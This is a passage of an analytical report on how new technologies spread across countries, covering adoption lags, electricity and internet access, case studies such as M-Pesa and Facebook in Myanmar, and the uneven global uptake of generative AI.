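| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 | 19 to 71 | 46 |
| Cellphone | 1973 | 71 | 14 | 11 to 19 | 43 |
| Internet | 1983 | 43 | 6 | 1 to 9 | 44 |
| 2G network | 1991 | 23 | 8 | 4 to 11 | 110 |
| 3G network | 2001 | 43 | 7 | 2 to 10 | 98 |
| 4G network | 2009 | 32 | 2 | −1 to 4 | 135 |

A tenth of the countries got the telephone within about a year of its invention, while another tenth waited 92 years or more, until at least 1968. The slowest tenth waited until 1953 or later for electricity. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is 91 years for the telephone and 8 years for the internet.

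A lag of −1 year would mean that a country had 4G a year before it was invented. The estimates have a margin of error, so Fink and colleagues, like the earlier papers, accept arrival dates up to ten years before the invention.

The paper gives intensity as a logarithm, which the last column converts to a percentage of the advanced level. For electricity the logarithm is −0.77, and *e*^(−0.77) is about 0.46, or 46 percent. The method assumes that use rises in proportion to income, so the 46 percent already allows for the smaller incomes of poorer countries. At that intensity, a country that has had electricity for as long as an advanced economy but has a tenth of its income per person uses roughly a twentieth as much electricity per person.

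Fink and colleagues read these averages as figures for developing economies, but the averages seem to include advanced economies too, so the real gap is probably wider. For example, the table has 98 estimates for the three mobile networks, and elsewhere the paper counts 15 of those 98 as coming from advanced economies. Including advanced economies raises the average because they set the benchmark of 100. This would explain why the paper gives developing economies an overall intensity of 53 percent in one place and 44 percent in another, where it separates the two groups. If all 17 advanced economies in the study are among the 73 countries with an estimate for electricity, the figure for the others would be about 37 percent instead of 46.

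For warnings, intensity of use matters as much as the adoption lag, because low use can delay the point at which a country has enough experience of its own to act on. A country where the internet arrived six years after its invention, but where few people used it much, might have had little experience of online fraud for years afterwards. Its officials would have had to learn from other countries or wait.

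### How reliable are these lags?

Only 1,275 of the 2,233 estimates (57 percent), each for one technology in one country, passed the quality checks. The rest were too imprecise to use or dated the technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. The pass rate was lower for the telephone (49 of 139 countries) than for electricity (73 of 118).

Comin and Hobijn give three reasons why about a third of their estimates failed similar checks. Some data are too noisy to show the bend in the curve. In some African countries, growth in use sped up over time instead of slowing down, following upheavals such as decolonisation or civil war. Some records begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve is already nearly flat.

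These failures can bias the average in different directions. Leaving out a country whose records start late may remove an early adopter. But Comin and Hobijn suspect that the missing data make poor countries look faster than they were, because the gaps are worst for the old technologies that spread most slowly. If so, countries with a usable estimate for the telephone will tend to be better documented, and a typical poor country may have waited longer than the table shows.

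The internet passed in 43 of 45 countries, but those 45 are less than a third of the countries in the study. The 2002 usage lags cover 123 countries, and in 51 of them, people used the internet less than Americans had at any time since web browsers appeared in 1993. The six-year average is a reasonable estimate for the 43 countries, but it is little guide to the slowest ones, which may not be among the 45.

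A more basic difficulty is that the lag depends on which year is chosen as the year of invention. Fink and colleagues date both cellphones and electric cars to 1973, the year of the first public call from a portable phone and of a General Motors electric car prototype. The mean lag is 37 years for electric cars, much longer than for cellphones, and 56 years for solar power, which they date to a silicon cell of 1954. For much of that delay, the technology was too expensive for almost anyone, in rich countries as well as poor ones. So a long average lag doesn't always mean a long wait after the leading countries adopted a technology, and the difference between countries is more informative for this report's question than the average.

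How long a country waits for a technology depends more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies, considered alone, account for 58 percent of the variation in lags, while differences between countries account for 28 percent. A country's record helps predict whether it will get a technology earlier or later than others, but it is a poor guide to how many years it will wait.

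### Did the pattern change after 1990?

The delay before new technologies reach countries has been shrinking for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster, on average, than one invented ten years earlier. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the digital revolution didn't start it.

Fink and colleagues find that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell faster in developing economies than in advanced ones, by 1.22 percent versus 0.68 percent for each later year of invention. Their fitted trends imply that a technology invented in 1880 took about 45 years to reach a developing economy and 26 years to reach an advanced one, while a technology invented in 1980 took about 13 years to reach either.

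When they split the data at 1990, the results for lags and intensity point in different directions:

| Change per later year of invention | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag, inventions before 1990 | −0.57% | −0.97% |
| Adoption lag, inventions after 1990 | −6.99% | −5.44% |
| Intensity of use, inventions before 1990 | 0 (benchmark) | −0.29% |
| Intensity of use, inventions after 1990 | 0 (benchmark) | +1.22% |

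Before 1990, developing economies were catching up with advanced economies in how soon they got new technologies but falling behind in how much they used them. After 1990, the delay in getting new technologies shrank faster in advanced economies, while developing economies began to catch up in how much they used them.

The reversal in lags is weak evidence. It depends on 12 estimates from advanced economies, and Fink and colleagues advise caution. The advanced and developing rates differ by 1.55 percentage points, but the standard error on the advanced rate alone is 3.46 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference is also small in years, since the fitted trends put developing economies about a year behind advanced ones for both 2G and 4G. When both groups' lags are falling towards zero, the gap between them can grow in percentage terms while remaining about a year.

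The convergence in intensity has a different weakness. The only technologies in the "after 1990" group are 2G, 3G and 4G. The internet counts as an older technology because it dates from 1983, and its intensity in the main table is 44. The three mobile networks are measured by how many people live within range of a signal, so a farmer who lives near a mast but has never owned a phone counts as much as a teenager who is online all day. Coverage can't exceed 100 percent of the population, so countries were bound to become more alike once the leaders reached that limit.

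Coverage probably also explains why developing economies, with an intensity of 135, seem to use 4G more than advanced ones. In this method, predicted use rises with income. If a rich country and a poor country both have signals almost everywhere, the poor one gets a high score because it has far more coverage than its income would predict.

According to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, 97 percent of people live within range of a 3G network or better, but 76 percent use the internet. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. The data therefore support the claim that newer networks reached poor countries quickly, but not that people there used them as much as people in rich countries did.

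The WIPO paper's abstract also gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies from after 2000. But the only such technologies in the paper's results are 3G and 4G, whose mean lags of 7 and 2 years can't average to 15, so the detailed results are safer to use.

### People without electricity or internet in 2026

An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, but many people there may still lack it. Thomas Edison began lighting Pearl Street in New York in 1882. In 2024, 142 years later, 655 million people had no electricity, according to the World Bank (2026). More than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

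In 2010, 1,141 million people had no electricity, according to *Tracking SDG7* (2026) from Sustainable Energy for All (SEforALL), an international organisation that promotes access to energy. The number has since fallen a long way, but progress has slowed. In 2024 about 89 million people gained electricity, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because population growth offset most of the gain (SEforALL, 2026).

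In Africa, population growth offset nearly all the new electricity connections. The continent has connected 453 million people since 2010, but the number without power fell only from 591 million to 581 million over the same period, by SEforALL's count. Later figures may be better, since Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues (2026) report faster gains after this period in *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025*, a commentary from the International Energy Agency.

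Internet use has spread much faster. ITU estimates that 6.3 billion people are online in 2026 and 2 billion are not. The Singapore Consensus puts the number offline much higher, at 3.7 billion, but ITU's figure is the better one to use because ITU compiles the statistics. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries.

Last year's ITU report, the 2025 edition, gave 23 percent for low-income countries and 94 percent for high-income ones. ITU revises its earlier estimates as new data come in, so part of the apparent jump from 23 to 32 percent may be a correction, and comparing the two reports would not give a reliable growth rate.

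People who are online in poor countries also use the internet less. A mobile broadband subscription carries about 20 gigabytes a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones. Price is one likely reason. In the median country, a basic mobile data plan costs 1.2 percent of average income. Among the least developed countries, the median is 6.1 percent, and people who earn less than average pay a larger share of their income.

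Cost also limits who gets access within a country, or even within a village. The World Bank notes that many households can't afford the connection fee or the wiring even where power lines already run. These households lack electricity in places that have had it for years, and neither an adoption lag nor a coverage map would show this.

People in the countryside usually wait longer for these technologies. Worldwide, 82 percent of people in cities use the internet, compared with 63 percent in rural areas. This 19-point gap combines differences within countries and between them, because a larger share of people in poor countries live in the countryside. The gap inside a particular country could be much wider or narrower. The worldwide gap between men and women is smaller, with 79 percent of men and 74 percent of women online. In rural sub-Saharan Africa, the number of people without electricity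 rose from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024.

National totals can also hide differences in arrival dates within a country. The first telephones, power lines and internet connections mostly went to people who could pay for them, so the early part of a country's curve reflects their access. A ministry in the capital may have been online since the 1990s while some villages are still offline. Its officials would have had decades to see how the internet affects its users, and could prepare for its arrival in the villages if they considered the villagers' needs as well as their own.

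## Did countries that got these technologies late adapt better for having waited?

A country that gets a technology later than others could benefit from the wait. Its officials can copy rules that other countries have tested. Its people can buy a cheaper, more reliable version, and may be able to skip equipment that the new technology has made unnecessary, which economists call leapfrogging. These benefits all depend on someone having learned to use the technology well by the time it arrives, and even the first adopters of electricity took decades to do that.

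### Electric motors in American factories

Edison was selling electricity in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from it until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay by comparing the dynamo, an early generator, with the computer. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

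In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors usually kept the shafts and used each motor to turn one section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. They could then arrange the machines on a single floor, in the order that materials passed through the factory. The building could be lighter because it no longer had to hold up the shafting, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the full change from 1880 to 1930 and considers the extra output more important than the energy saved.

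David and Wright think the delay happened mainly because the old factories still worked, so replacing them wasn't profitable. Electricity also stayed expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies, regulated by states instead of towns, lowered the price. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers now had a strong reason to reorganise the work as well as the machines.

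Because these changes happened at the same time, we can't credit the whole surge to better use of electricity. But in 1919, when electric motors already supplied just over half of the power in American factories, most of the gain in productivity and much of the adaptation were still to come.

### Britain and Japan caught up quickly

Britain had many small electricity companies and no national grid when Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926. Engineers built most of the grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones.

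By 1930, Japan had switched to electric power more completely than America had, although it relied entirely on borrowed technology. Many Japanese workshops had never had a steam engine. With a small motor, a weaving shed could go straight from hand looms to power looms. Small match factories survived competition from two large new companies by buying German machines that ran on small motors. David and Wright conclude that a follower can adopt a mature technology "without having to retrace all the steps and mis-steps" of the pioneer.

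This is good evidence that waiting can help, at least in getting machines into factories. The gains from using them varied more. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937. That was faster than the 0.6 percent before the First World War, but far below the American rate of the 1920s. Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued pound for part of this period.

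An earlier version of the paper, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), suggests that schooling mattered too. American employers could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly. In Britain the old apprenticeships were declining, and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them, so a firm that copied the layout of an American factory couldn't count on finding workers with similar schooling.

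Japan did better, and its productivity grew 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s on the estimate David and Wright prefer. On an older estimate, growth slowed that decade, so the size of Japan's gain is uncertain. Both countries also had engineers, factories and functioning governments before the new motors came. Many of the countries that waited until the 1950s for electricity had much less to build on.

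### Did late adopters catch up in income?

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies, which allows a broader test. They found that countries came to differ less in how late they adopted technologies but more in how intensively they used them, and asked how much of the growing income gap between countries came from these two trends. Average income per person in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000.

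Comin and Mestieri put their estimated trends into a model of economic growth. In the model, new technologies are more productive than old ones, and a country's output depends on how soon it gets them and how much it uses them. The pace of invention jumps in 1765, the year of James Watt's steam engine. Non-Western countries start with an average adoption lag 42.5 years longer than the Western one, and use technologies about 55 percent as intensively. Running the model with one trend switched off shows what that trend contributes:

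| What changes after the Industrial Revolution | Growth in the income gap, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags shrink and intensity of use diverges, as estimated | 2.95 times |
| Only intensity of use diverges | 3.5 times |
| Only lags shrink | almost none |
| Neither changes | 2.1 times |
| Actual history | 3.9 times |

The model therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the actual widening. In the nineteenth century, adoption lags and intensity of use each explain about half of the modeled growth in the gap. In the twentieth, shrinking lags brought incomes closer together, but the gap kept growing because of the difference in intensity.

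The last simulation, which measures the losses from waiting most directly, holds lags and intensity at their starting levels. Non-Western countries then begin to benefit from the Industrial Revolution about 80 years later than Western ones, and the income gap doubles. Any lessons they learned while waiting would have had to be very valuable to make up for that.

Once late adopters had a technology, they used it about half as much as early adopters did, allowing for income. If waiting generally prepared countries well, we might expect them to have used it at least as much. This doesn't prove that waiting made them worse at using it, because bad roads or a lack of credit could cause both late arrival and low use, and Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why use diverged. Their figures also measure how much countries used a technology, not how well they adapted to it.

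### Mobile money in Kenya

The best-known success by a late adopter is M-Pesa, a Kenyan service that lets people keep money on a mobile phone and send it by text message. A customer hands cash to a local agent, who adds the same amount to the customer's account. A son working in Nairobi can send part of his wages to his mother's phone, and she collects the cash from an agent near her village. Around 2015, Kenya had 2,700 cash machines but 110,000 agents, and at least one person in 96 percent of households used the service. Kenyans had skipped much of the branch banking that richer countries built first.

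Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, published the main study of its effects in 2016. They first surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned several times until 2014. Because people choose whether to use M-Pesa, comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. Suri and Jack instead compared households that gained many agents nearby with households that gained few:

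*y* = *α* + *β*Δ*A* + *φX* + *γ* + *ε*

Here *y* is an outcome in 2014, such as the logarithm of consumption per person, and Δ*A* is the change between 2008 and 2010 in the number of agents within a kilometre. *X* is the age and sex of the head of the household. *γ* is a constant for each location, an administrative area of about 3,000 households, so the equation compares households in the same location. *β* is the effect of one more agent, *α* is the overall constant, and *ε* is the variation the other terms don't explain.

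The effects were largest in households headed by women. Those that gained six agents consumed about 18.5 percent more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9.2 percentage points lower. Applying the results to the whole country, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of the total, out of extreme poverty, and led 185,000 women to take up business or retail as their main work.

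The results for other households are less secure. When Suri and Jack measured growth in consumption since 2008 instead of its level in 2014, they found no clear average effect across all households, though the effect was still positive for those headed by women. They had also lost touch with 35 percent of the original households outside Nairobi and dropped Nairobi from the survey after 2011, but their main results held when they adjusted for the missing households.

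In *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere fiercely criticised Suri and Jack's M-Pesa study for having no control group. They also complained that agents might have set up where people were already getting richer. The first complaint seems too strong, since households with few new agents serve as a comparison group. On the second, Suri and Jack had found that before M-Pesa, consumption in places that later gained many agents was no different from consumption elsewhere. This makes reverse causation less likely but can't rule it out the way a randomised trial would.

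A better objection is that new businesses take customers from old ones. If a woman opens a vegetable stall with money sent through M-Pesa, the stall down the road may lose half its trade. If the family that loses trade lives in the same location but has fewer agents nearby, the comparison counts both her gain and their loss in M-Pesa's favor. Bateman and colleagues add that nearly 46 percent of small Kenyan businesses close within a year. The estimate of 194,000 households could well be too high for these reasons.

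The evidence that mobile money helps people through emergencies is stronger, because it comes from several countries. African Arguments' *The rise of mobile money in sub-Saharan Africa* (2022) describes research which found that when illness struck, families using M-Pesa spent more on health care and kept up their other payments. Families without it cut back on other things, and some took their children out of school. Randomised trials in Mozambique and Uganda found similar benefits. J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials, reviewed 28 randomised trials of digital financial services and also concluded that mobile money makes families more financially resilient.

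But waiting doesn't explain M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, very well. Kenya got telephones and banks late, but it was among the first countries to get mobile money. Companies in South Africa and the Philippines had introduced similar services only shortly before, so there was little experience to copy. M-Pesa grew out of a British aid project that gave the phone company Vodafone £1 million. Its designers expected to offer small loans, but learned from Kenyans using the service that customers mostly wanted to send money.

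Because Kenya was early, it also had no tested rules for the problems that followed. M-Shwari, a bank account run through M-Pesa, let customers borrow within moments. By 2019 it had more than 15 million accounts in a country of 50 million people. Bateman and colleagues describe young people borrowing to gamble online. Kenya was only starting to regulate phone-based lenders in 2018. A country that leapfrogs loses some of the advantage of being late, because it reaches the next set of problems before anyone else has solved them.

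### How often does leapfrogging work?

In *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* (2014), Comin argued that the potential for leapfrogging is "over-hyped". He wrote that people in poor countries have found impressive uses for mobile phones, but people in rich countries have found even more. The median non-Western country used the internet about a third as intensively as Western countries did, even after allowing for income.

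Comin attributes this to knowledge. A firm has to understand a technology before it can tell whether the technology solves any of its problems, and it usually gets that understanding from using an earlier one. In research with Mestieri, Comin also found that countries with a technological lead in some sector around 1500 tended to create schools that taught the relevant skills, which helped them adopt later inventions. If he is right, a country that waits without using the earlier technology falls further behind in the knowledge it needs. But Comin offers this as the most natural explanation, and his figures don't rule out others.

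M-Pesa partly supports him. Kenyans skipped bank branches, but the service still needed phones, which 96 percent of households owned, and agents whom people trusted with their cash. VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households*, which covers a study of the arrival of agents in rural Uganda, concludes that agents alone are not enough to get households to use mobile money. That conclusion is based partly on a separate study, in which a combined programme raised both use and savings. In South Africa, two large phone companies closed their mobile money services, partly because so many people already had bank accounts. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) judged that use was still mostly limited outside the most successful countries. Kenya had an unusual combination of many phones and few banks.

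### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar's military rulers kept the country almost entirely offline. In 2011, when a nominally civilian government began to open the country up, about 1 percent of people used the internet and a SIM card cost hundreds of dollars. In 2014 two foreign companies began selling SIM cards for about $1.50. By 2018 roughly 20 million of Myanmar's approximately 53 million people used Facebook. Most had never used email or a search engine, and the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported that for most users Facebook was the internet.

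In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 the UN mission called for prosecutors to investigate senior generals for genocide. It found that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred, and that the company's response had been "slow and ineffective". Mission staff had reported a post four times because it threatened a human rights defender, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules.

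No one knows how much of the violence Facebook caused. The mission asked for an independent investigation of Facebook's role and regretted that the company could not provide figures on hate speech in Myanmar. The Rohingya had already been persecuted for decades, and the army could have burned villages without Facebook. But the case does show how long it took to respond to a danger that many people had seen.

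Facebook commissioned its own assessment from BSR, a human rights consultancy. When BSR's report came out in November 2018, Facebook accepted that it had not done enough before that year to stop people using its site to incite violence. BSR also found that many users had little idea how to judge what they read online, and that Myanmar's laws offered weak protection. According to a Reuters investigation in August 2018, only two of the people reviewing posts for Facebook in early 2015 could read Burmese. By the time of the investigation, there were about 60. Software didn't work well in their place, partly because many people in Myanmar typed with a non-standard font that was hard for software to read.

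People elsewhere had already learned that new media could spread ethnic hatred. Radio broadcasts incited killings in Rwanda in 1994, and Kenyans sent hateful text messages during the violence after their 2007 election. Before Kenya's next election, in 2013, mobile operators screened bulk political messages.

Some people in Myanmar knew this history or had reached the same conclusion on their own. In spring 2014 activists started a campaign against hate speech. That July, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook before riots in Mandalay that killed two people. In 2015 David Madden, an entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the company risked playing the role that radio had played in Rwanda.

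The Mandalay riots came 37 months before the attacks of August 2017. A response within three years would have given a positive adaptation margin, but moderation was still inadequate a year after the attacks. The people who understood the warning had no power over Facebook's hiring, and Facebook had little commercial reason to hurry in a small, poor market. Myanmar's government could have pressured the company, but the army was itself spreading hatred, sometimes through pages disguised as entertainment sites. In Kenya, the operators who screened messages worked in the country and answered to its regulators.

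Much of the harm also fell on people who did not use these technologies. Staying offline would not have protected a Rohingya villager from attack by people who used Facebook.

### Which conditions does waiting supply?

| Case | What helped or hurt most | What waiting supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Factories in Japan | Small motors, and many workshops with no steam engines to replace | A proven and affordable motor |
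| Factories in Britain | A national grid, but too few suitably trained workers | A proven motor and factory layout |
| Mobile money in Kenya | Many phones, few banks and a large network of agents | Cheap phones |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Few Burmese-speaking moderators, and an army that spread hatred | Cheap phones and early warnings |

We can't estimate how often waiting helps from these cases, because they are famous ones, chosen because they turned out unusually well or badly. In all of them, waiting gave people a better or cheaper product. In three, it also gave them useful knowledge. The exception was Kenya, where mobile money was too new for that.

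Cheap products also spread faster, which leaves people less time to adapt. American factory owners had about 40 years to get used to electric motors, partly because replacing a factory was so expensive. In Myanmar, the price of a SIM card fell to almost nothing, and millions of people came online within about four years. A late adopter may have longer to prepare before a technology arrives, but much less time between its first use and its widespread use.

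None of the four got trained workers or willing institutions just by waiting. A factory owner in Osaka could buy a German machine and a motor and start work. To use what Rwanda and Kenya had learned, Myanmar needed people who could read Burmese, a company willing to pay them, and a government that wanted the hatred to stop. In terms of the adaptation margin, waiting can give a country earlier warning, but it shortens the response time only if the country can buy or copy the response.

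## How fast is AI reaching different populations?

Generative AI has spread quickly because anyone who already has a smartphone and an internet connection can start using a chatbot in minutes. But it has spread unevenly. In the second quarter of 2026, about 29 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used it, compared with 16 percent in the Global South. The South seems to be about two to two and a half years behind, and the poorest countries are probably much further behind.

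The Global North here means rich industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea. The Global South means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America, and parts of Asia.

### A growing gap and a steady ratio

These figures come from Microsoft, which tracks 147 economies. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) covers both halves of 2025, and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) adds the first quarter of 2026. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, gives the second-quarter averages from Microsoft's latest report, released on 21 September.

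| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, with adoption growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South when measured in percentage points. But the North started from a higher level. Relative to their starting levels, the two grew at almost the same rate over the whole period, with the share of users rising by 26 percent in the North and 24 percent in the South.

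The gap in percentage points measures how many more people per hundred have used AI themselves, which matters to a bank looking for staff who know what a chatbot can do. The ratio is a better guide to whether the South is catching up, because when two populations follow the same S-shaped curve a few years apart, the gap in points widens for a while even if the delay never changes. The data so far fit that pattern, with the South neither catching up nor clearly falling further behind.

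### How many years behind is the South?

If both regions keep growing by about the same percentage each year, the delay is the time the North needs to multiply its share by 1.78. The North's share grew by about 26 percent between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which is roughly a year. That gives

ln(1.78) / ln(1.26) ≈ 2.5 years.

If the North instead gained the same number of points every year, the answer is 12.6 / 5.9, or about 2.1 years. Both calculations extend a short trend back into years that the regional series doesn't cover.

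Other evidence sets rough limits on how far the South is behind the North. Microsoft reports that the number of AI users grew by 35 percent worldwide and by 25 percent in the United States between October 2024 and the end of 2025. If the North's growth was between those rates, 18 to 20 percent of its people already used AI in October 2024. That is more than the South's share in mid-2026, so the delay is at least a year and a half. It is unlikely to exceed three and a half years, because ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

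Individual countries can be well ahead of their region or well behind it. In the first quarter of 2026, South Africa's share was 23.1 percent, slightly above Japan's 22.5 percent, according to IT-Online. The United States, which builds many of the best models, ranked only 21st. State and county data in Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* show that use also varies within the country.

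### How Microsoft counts users

Microsoft observes AI use on Windows computers whose owners share data with it, and estimates the rest. The method, as Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe it, is:

*AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor*

1. Microsoft counts the Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini. It leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, since such people may do most of their browsing elsewhere.
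2. Where few people share data, as in parts of Europe, it mixes the country's figure with the global average. A country with half the average rate of sharing gets half its own figure and half the global one.
3. It multiplies the result by an estimate of the share of people who have a PC or tablet. This scale starts at 10 percent, so even the country with the fewest devices gets 10 percent.
4. It scales the result up for phones, using the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country.

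The last step assumes that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they divide the rest of their browsing. Suppose 5 percent of a country's people use AI on a computer, and mobile traffic is twice desktop traffic. Microsoft would estimate that 10 percent use AI on a phone. It would then add the two figures and subtract the overlap expected if phone use and computer use were unrelated, for a total of 14.5 percent. But if everyone who uses AI on a computer also uses it on a phone, the correct total is 10 percent. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, and that their assumptions about phones are hard to check.

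The estimate could also be too low. A farmer who asks a chatbot for advice through a messaging app may never visit any of the 19 services, and there may be few Windows users nearby with similar habits. The phone estimate therefore matters most in the countries where Microsoft has the least data to base it on.

Microsoft also warns that it has little data from Russia, Iran and parts of China, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning. Microsoft gives some countries a shared regional figure because it has too little data on each one. For example, Angola, Madagascar, Malawi and Mozambique all have 8.91 percent for the first half of 2025.

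### The poorest countries are further behind

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), subtitled *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* and published in August, gives a much bleaker picture of the poorest countries. It estimates the share of internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025:

| Country income group | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
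| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries had reliable internet access in 2024, according to the ITU figure that Misra and colleagues cite. The 0.7 percent of internet users there who use AI therefore make up roughly one in 530 people, compared with nearly one in four in high-income countries.

Misra and colleagues estimate that 46 percent of internet users in Malawi, a low-income country, use AI. The World Bank counts only ChatGPT, and many people in poor countries use other services, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between the two sources. The Malawi figure comes from dividing a regional estimate of AI use by a small number of people online, and the 10 percent floor for devices may have raised it further. Microsoft's figures for the poorest countries are probably much too high. Correcting them would change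 the South's average by less than a percentage point, though, because only about a tenth of its people live in low-income countries.

For larger countries, other evidence fits Microsoft's figures fairly well. Microsoft's 14 percent for India implies about 140 million users, which is plausible given Altman's statement that more than 100 million people in India use ChatGPT every week. According to business surveys in the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, about 23 percent of formal firms in India use some form of AI, compared with 43 percent in the United States. The US rate is 1.9 times India's, almost the same as Microsoft's ratio for individuals in early 2025.

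### What holds people back?

Part of the gap comes from internet access. Microsoft reports that 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing AI users by people online gives about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South. This adjustment lowers the North-to-South ratio of AI use from 1.79 to 1.30, so access accounts for roughly half of the gap in proportional terms.

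Misra and colleagues argue that access, rather than lack of interest, is the main barrier in the least connected countries. In the 15 countries with the lowest internet use for which they had separate estimates, an average of 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. In Pakistan, about a third of people online did.

This probably overstates how much new internet connections would increase AI use. The first people online in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than those still waiting, and Misra and colleagues caution that newcomers may take up AI more slowly. The World Bank's ChatGPT figures also show much lower use among internet users in poorer countries.

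AI use tends to be higher in richer countries (rank correlation 0.83), but there are large exceptions. In the first half of 2025, 25 percent of working-age people in Jordan used AI, compared with 17 percent in Japan, where income per person is more than seven times as high.

AI use also varies by age. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Misra and colleagues, 23 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT, but only 6 percent of those aged 65 and over had. Microsoft's series covers only people aged 15 to 64 and doesn't separate men from women. Fewer women than men are online, so women would be behind even if women and men online were equally likely to use AI.

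User counts also don't show how much people do with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. The World Bank describes AI use in South Asia as relatively basic, and finds that Indian firms trail American firms by more in advanced applications than in overall AI use. Its comparison leaves out informal businesses, which may use AI less.

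Governments in poorer countries mostly use predictive AI, which makes forecasts or assigns scores instead of producing text. They use it to support decisions, analyse maps and give early warnings of events such as floods. Officials who work with a flood forecast every day may still know little about what a chatbot or AI agent can do.

### Japan, South Korea and language

AI also has to work in people's own languages. Microsoft credits models' improved Japanese with part of the rapid growth in AI use in Japan. On a standard test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 50 percent in Japanese and GPT-4o about 80 percent, and the gap with English narrowed from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87 percent in Japanese, two points above its English score.

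The share of working-age Japanese who use AI rose from 16.7 percent in the first half of 2025 to 22.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026. It reached 24.7 percent in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Japanese developers uploaded 129 percent more code changes to GitHub, a site for sharing software, than a year earlier, compared with a global increase of 78 percent.

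Microsoft describes Japan's first-quarter rise of 3.4 points as more than three times as fast as the global average, but the global rise was 1.5 points, so Japan's was a little over twice as fast. Language doesn't fully explain the rise, because GPT-4o was available in 2024, well before the jump in early 2026. In the meantime, models got better at many other things, and Japan was introducing new AI policies.

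South Korea is a similar case, with the same difficulty. GPT-3.5, the best free model at the time, scored 16 on a Korean university entrance test, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. AI use in South Korea rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later. But Microsoft also credits government policy and an April 2025 craze for making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

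Better language skills in AI models don't seem to be enough for rapid adoption. The benchmark Microsoft uses to track progress covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, yet none of the 15 countries where AI use is growing fastest is in sub-Saharan Africa. Japan and South Korea already had fast internet, plenty of devices and high incomes when models became good at their languages, so language may have been their last big obstacle. A Yoruba speaker in rural Nigeria may face several others. Even when a model becomes useful in a language, its safeguards may work less well in that language than in others.

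### Is AI spreading faster than the internet did?

The World Bank thinks AI is spreading on an unprecedented scale. It estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. When ChatGPT launched, more than 70 percent of its traffic came from the United States, but within six months middle-income countries accounted for half.

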